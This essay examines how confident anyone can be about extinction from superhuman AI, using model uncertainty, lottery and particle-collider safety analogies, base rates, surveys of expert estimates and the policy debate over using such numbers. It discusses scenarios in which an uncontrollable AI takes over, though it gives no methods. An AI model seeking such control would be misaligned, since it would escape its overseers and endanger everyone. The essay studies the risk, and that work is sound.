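*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* illustrates this point with two imaginary people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most mental work.) Alice says that we are on track to build an AI smarter than humans, that nobody knows how to control one or how to persuade people not to build it, and that every plausible scenario she can think of ends with the AI taking over. Bob answers that people are bad at predicting new technology, so her estimate should be much lower. The author once heard Bob's argument from someone defending an estimate of 0.5% against one of about 10%, and another time from someone defending 10% against 90%. Because the argument supports 0.5% and 10% equally well, it can't be what determines either number.

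According to the essay, Alice and Bob's underlying disagreement is about whether success or failure is the default when building superhuman AI. Success is the default in commercial aviation, where after decades of practice a crash usually takes several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a broken radio and a pilot who skips the checklist. New software fails by default. It usually crashes on its first run, and if the programmer fixes the first bug, the second is enough to crash it again. The author thinks failure is also the default when a competent adversary is trying to break the system, and that building superhuman AI involves both the problems of new software and such an adversary.

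If failure is the default, not understanding the system is bad news. A head of computer security who believes her company's network is insecure shouldn't become more optimistic when she learns that she doesn't fully understand it. In the formula, her p(out) is nearly as high as her p(in), so doubting her own reasoning hardly changes the estimate.

The essay accepts that model uncertainty usually lowers an estimate as high as 99%, and sketches how someone might get from there to 90%. This person starts at 99% because nearly every concrete scenario she imagines ends in extinction. She thinks her picture of the future is almost certainly wrong, but that most surprises would make things worse. A few would help, such as regulation that delays the most dangerous systems by ten years, or researchers learning to read what goes on inside an AI and producing convincing evidence of the danger. Each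 of these stories is unlikely, but together they might have a 10% chance. If "almost certainly wrong" means that r is 10%, a final answer of 90% implies a p(out) of 89%. Her estimate stays high despite her low confidence in her own scenarios because she expects most of the ways she could be wrong to be bad.

The author also claims that 90% is not much harder to reach than 10%, since the chance that a new technology will cause extinction starts out near zero. Suppose it starts at 1 in 10,000. To reach 10%, Alice needs evidence about 1,100 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Getting from 10% to 90% takes a further factor of 81. That is the smaller step, as the essay says, but 81 is still a lot to get from arguments that nobody has been able to test. If she starts at 1%, reaching 10% takes a factor of only 11, and getting from there to 90% is the harder step.

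Commenters disputed the premise that failure is the default. One wrote that this premise depends on a model in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random, unfriendly goal, which is exactly what sceptics dispute. The author replied that the post wasn't meant to convince a sceptic by itself and that the case for failure by default has to come from elsewhere. Another commenter compared the situation to worrying about a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has produced. The doubt that matters is whether anyone can make the chemical, store it, or get it to react, not whether the bomb would be easy to defuse.

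I don't think the software comparison is enough by itself to predict extinction, since a program that crashes on its first run normally just stops. According to the essay, Alice must also believe that the default result of botching a superhuman AI is that everyone dies.

 

### Being 99.99999% sure of losing

People make arithmetic mistakes far more often than once in ten million calculations, so it may seem that nobody can be 99.99999% sure of anything, including that their lottery ticket will lose.

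*The Prediction Hierarchy* (RobinZ, 2010) presents an argument for gambling based on this thought, then rebuts it. A ticket costs $1 and has a one in 40 million chance of winning $1 million. You calculate a 99.9999975% probability that it will lose, but you surely couldn't make 40 million such predictions and be wrong only once, so you should claim no more than 99.99%. That leaves a 0.01% chance of winning, which is worth $100, so the argument concludes that you should buy the ticket.

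The argument wrongly sets p(out), the chance that the ticket wins if the calculation is wrong, to 1. RobinZ suggests falling back on something simpler and more reliable, in this case what we know about lotteries in general. Suppose a player in the lottery with 13,983,816 combinations thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has misunderstood the rules. If a ticket in a lottery she knows nothing about wins one time in a million, her overall chance of winning is about 1 in 13.8 million, almost the same as before. If she instead assumes that misunderstanding the rules means winning, her chance is about 1 in 1,000.

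Scott Alexander drew the general distinction later that year in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines a statistical model that gives an incumbent politician 999,999,999 chances in a billion of being re-elected. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence from outside the argument should be much lower, because more than one such model in a billion contains a bug that invalidates its result, and more than one time in a billion somebody publishes the results with the candidates swapped. If the model is flawed, we should move back towards what we believed before seeing it, which he puts at 50%, though he notes that incumbents usually do better.

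His most extreme case is a creationist text that puts the odds in favour of a creator at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The calculation may well be right for proteins that come together purely by chance, but the writer forgot to allow for the possibility that life didn't begin that way.

Alexander treats the lottery as an exception. Somebody may have rigged it, but a stranger has no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for any other player, so the possibility doesn't change Bob's chance of winning. (He allows that Bob's chance of "winning" does go up if the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot.) A player can therefore be 99.99999% sure of losing without being that sure she understands the lottery, because she would almost certainly lose under nearly any other account of it too. Yudkowsky and Soares count the outcome of superintelligence among the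 "easy calls", along with the lottery and the melting ice cube. For the comparison to hold, disaster would still have to follow in most of the cases where their account is wrong.

### Safety reports with mistakes in them

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to particle colliders. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

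Such flaws are not rare. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical articles if all received the scrutiny that the top journals get. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but the calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

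That analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth or the stars we see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. When they corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held even though the argument was unsound, so p(out) can also be very low.

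The cosmic-ray argument that Bunn used against Wagner also has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with a series of arguments, each a backup for the one before. Black holes should decay almost at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, which makes it hard for natural ones to be harmless while artificial ones are deadly. If they don't keep a charge either, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the earlier ones are wrong, so the chance that all of them fail is smaller than the chance that any one does.

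Crease (2016) objects to this sort of reasoning in *Unknown unknowns*, writing that people who invoke unknown dangers to close colliders do science a disservice. Ord and colleagues had anticipated the worry that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it might go wrong.

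The formula applies to both sides of the AI debate. Suppose an optimist's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but the chance would be even 1% if the argument were mistaken. He can keep his estimate near one in a million only if the chance of a mistake is well below 1 in 10,000. Ord and his co-authors point out that very high estimates have the same problem, since almost any alternative is lower. If r is 90% and p(out) is 10%, an estimate of 0.1% rises to about 1.1%, and an estimate of 99% falls to about 90%. So Bob is right that Alice should come down from 99%, but people with tiny estimates should raise theirs for the same reason.

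### Where the fallback number comes from

People usually take p(out) from a base rate, and the result depends on which past events they count.

The record of past technologies, which an optimist will cite, doesn't give a single estimate of the risk. Humanity has invented thousands of technologies and none has killed everyone. By Laplace's rule, after n trials without an event, the chance of the event next time is 1 in n + 2. That is 1 in 102 for 100 technologies and 1 in 10,002 for 10,000, so the answer depends on choices such as whether to count the steam engine and the steam locomotive as one invention or two. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies here, because nobody would be around to count a technology that had killed everyone.

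A pessimist may count first attempts at difficult engineering, which often fail, or species that met a more capable one, many of which died out. Neither record fits well, because failed rocket launches haven't endangered humanity, and the species that humans wiped out had not designed and trained humans.

Suppose Alice's reasoning gives 90% and she gives it a 50% chance of being sound. If she takes a p(out) of 0.1% from past technologies, she ends up at 45%. If she takes 30% from the fate of other species, she gets 60%, and if she takes 60% from first attempts, she gets 75%. All three base rates are invented. One commenter on RobinZ's post worried that the method leads back to "reference class tennis", in which each person keeps answering the other's comparison with one that better suits their own view.

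Toby Ord, commenting on the same post, pointed out that finding an error in a calculation doesn't always return us to what we believed before we did it. If the error is in a minor correction, the main result may still be roughly right. So p(out) should be the chance of catastrophe given the ways this argument is likely to fail. The comparison with other species is a poor fallback for someone who already argues that greater intelligence brings control. If she is wrong about that, the comparison probably fails for the same reason, and she has counted one idea twice.

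### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

Experts disagree widely about the overall risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered one of the survey's questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and that their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the very high ones pulled the mean well above the median.

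*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom", mostly secondhand and without a common definition of the term. The estimates include 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% from Yudkowsky, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

More estimates appeared in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then gave his own estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks. Klainerman's *Will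 AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures.

| Who | Chance of extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade |
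| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade |

These people are not all answering the same question. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody intervenes. If he thought intervention was 60% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 34%. Hubinger gave his personal view, not his employer's, and said the risk from today's models is low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

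Differences in wording can't account for the whole gap between 5% and 99.9%. At least some of these people must be badly wrong, and anyone making her own estimate should take that as a reason not to set r close to 1. This doubt matters most for the most extreme estimates. Even if Yampolskiy's reasoning, if correct, made doom certain, and doom still had a 50% chance if the reasoning were mistaken, he could justify 99.9% only if the chance of a mistake were no more than 1 in 500.

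Agreement is also weak evidence if everyone has read the same material. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey question. Since such models learn from human writing, their 10% estimate may reflect little more than the figures people have already published.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

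The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar cases, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. She can derive the probability from a theory, roughly as astronomers use thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses.

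The guesses differ even among people who have studied the question together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle who is right. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. We would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% confident that their scores would show the first is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore go undetected forever. This is a strong objection to trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It is much weaker against a choice between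 10% and 90%, where the scores would soon differ if there were any comparable events to score.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why the figures might be too low because, they argue, a government that wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it to those people. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever cites a high number. This political principle is respectable, but it doesn't bear on how large the danger is.

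Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could know the effect of restrictions if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that words like "negligible" are also estimates, but vaguer than numbers, and that numbers let people see how opinion shifts as evidence arrives. Her example is Metaculus's forecast of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident denials. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can forecast a war a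 few weeks ahead, when troops are already at the border. Extinction by AI has no such short deadline, but Hickman is right that forecasters can at least name in advance the events that would change their minds.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more bluntly that when somebody has to choose, and doing nothing is itself a choice, rough and contested probabilities are all there is to work with. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either.

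A government can sometimes choose without settling on a probability of extinction, much as a person with imprecise credences can. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the danger and costs as much as the government would spend to prevent 100,000 deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, the rule is worth having if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 8,000. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is well above that, and so is Yudkowsky's 95%. If the measure were instead a long halt that removed the same tenth of the danger but did as much harm as 100 million deaths, because it delayed cures for many diseases, the threshold would be 12.5%, and some experts' estimates would be above it and others below.

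Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. When billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up 1% seems to justify drastic measures, so the conclusion depends entirely on the guess. Their warning is most persuasive against the drastic halt, because the case for it depends on a figure nobody can defend. It is less persuasive against the rule, which demands little and which only someone very sure that the risk is tiny would reject. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. They needn't agree on a probability, as long as each thinks it is high enough to justify the delay.
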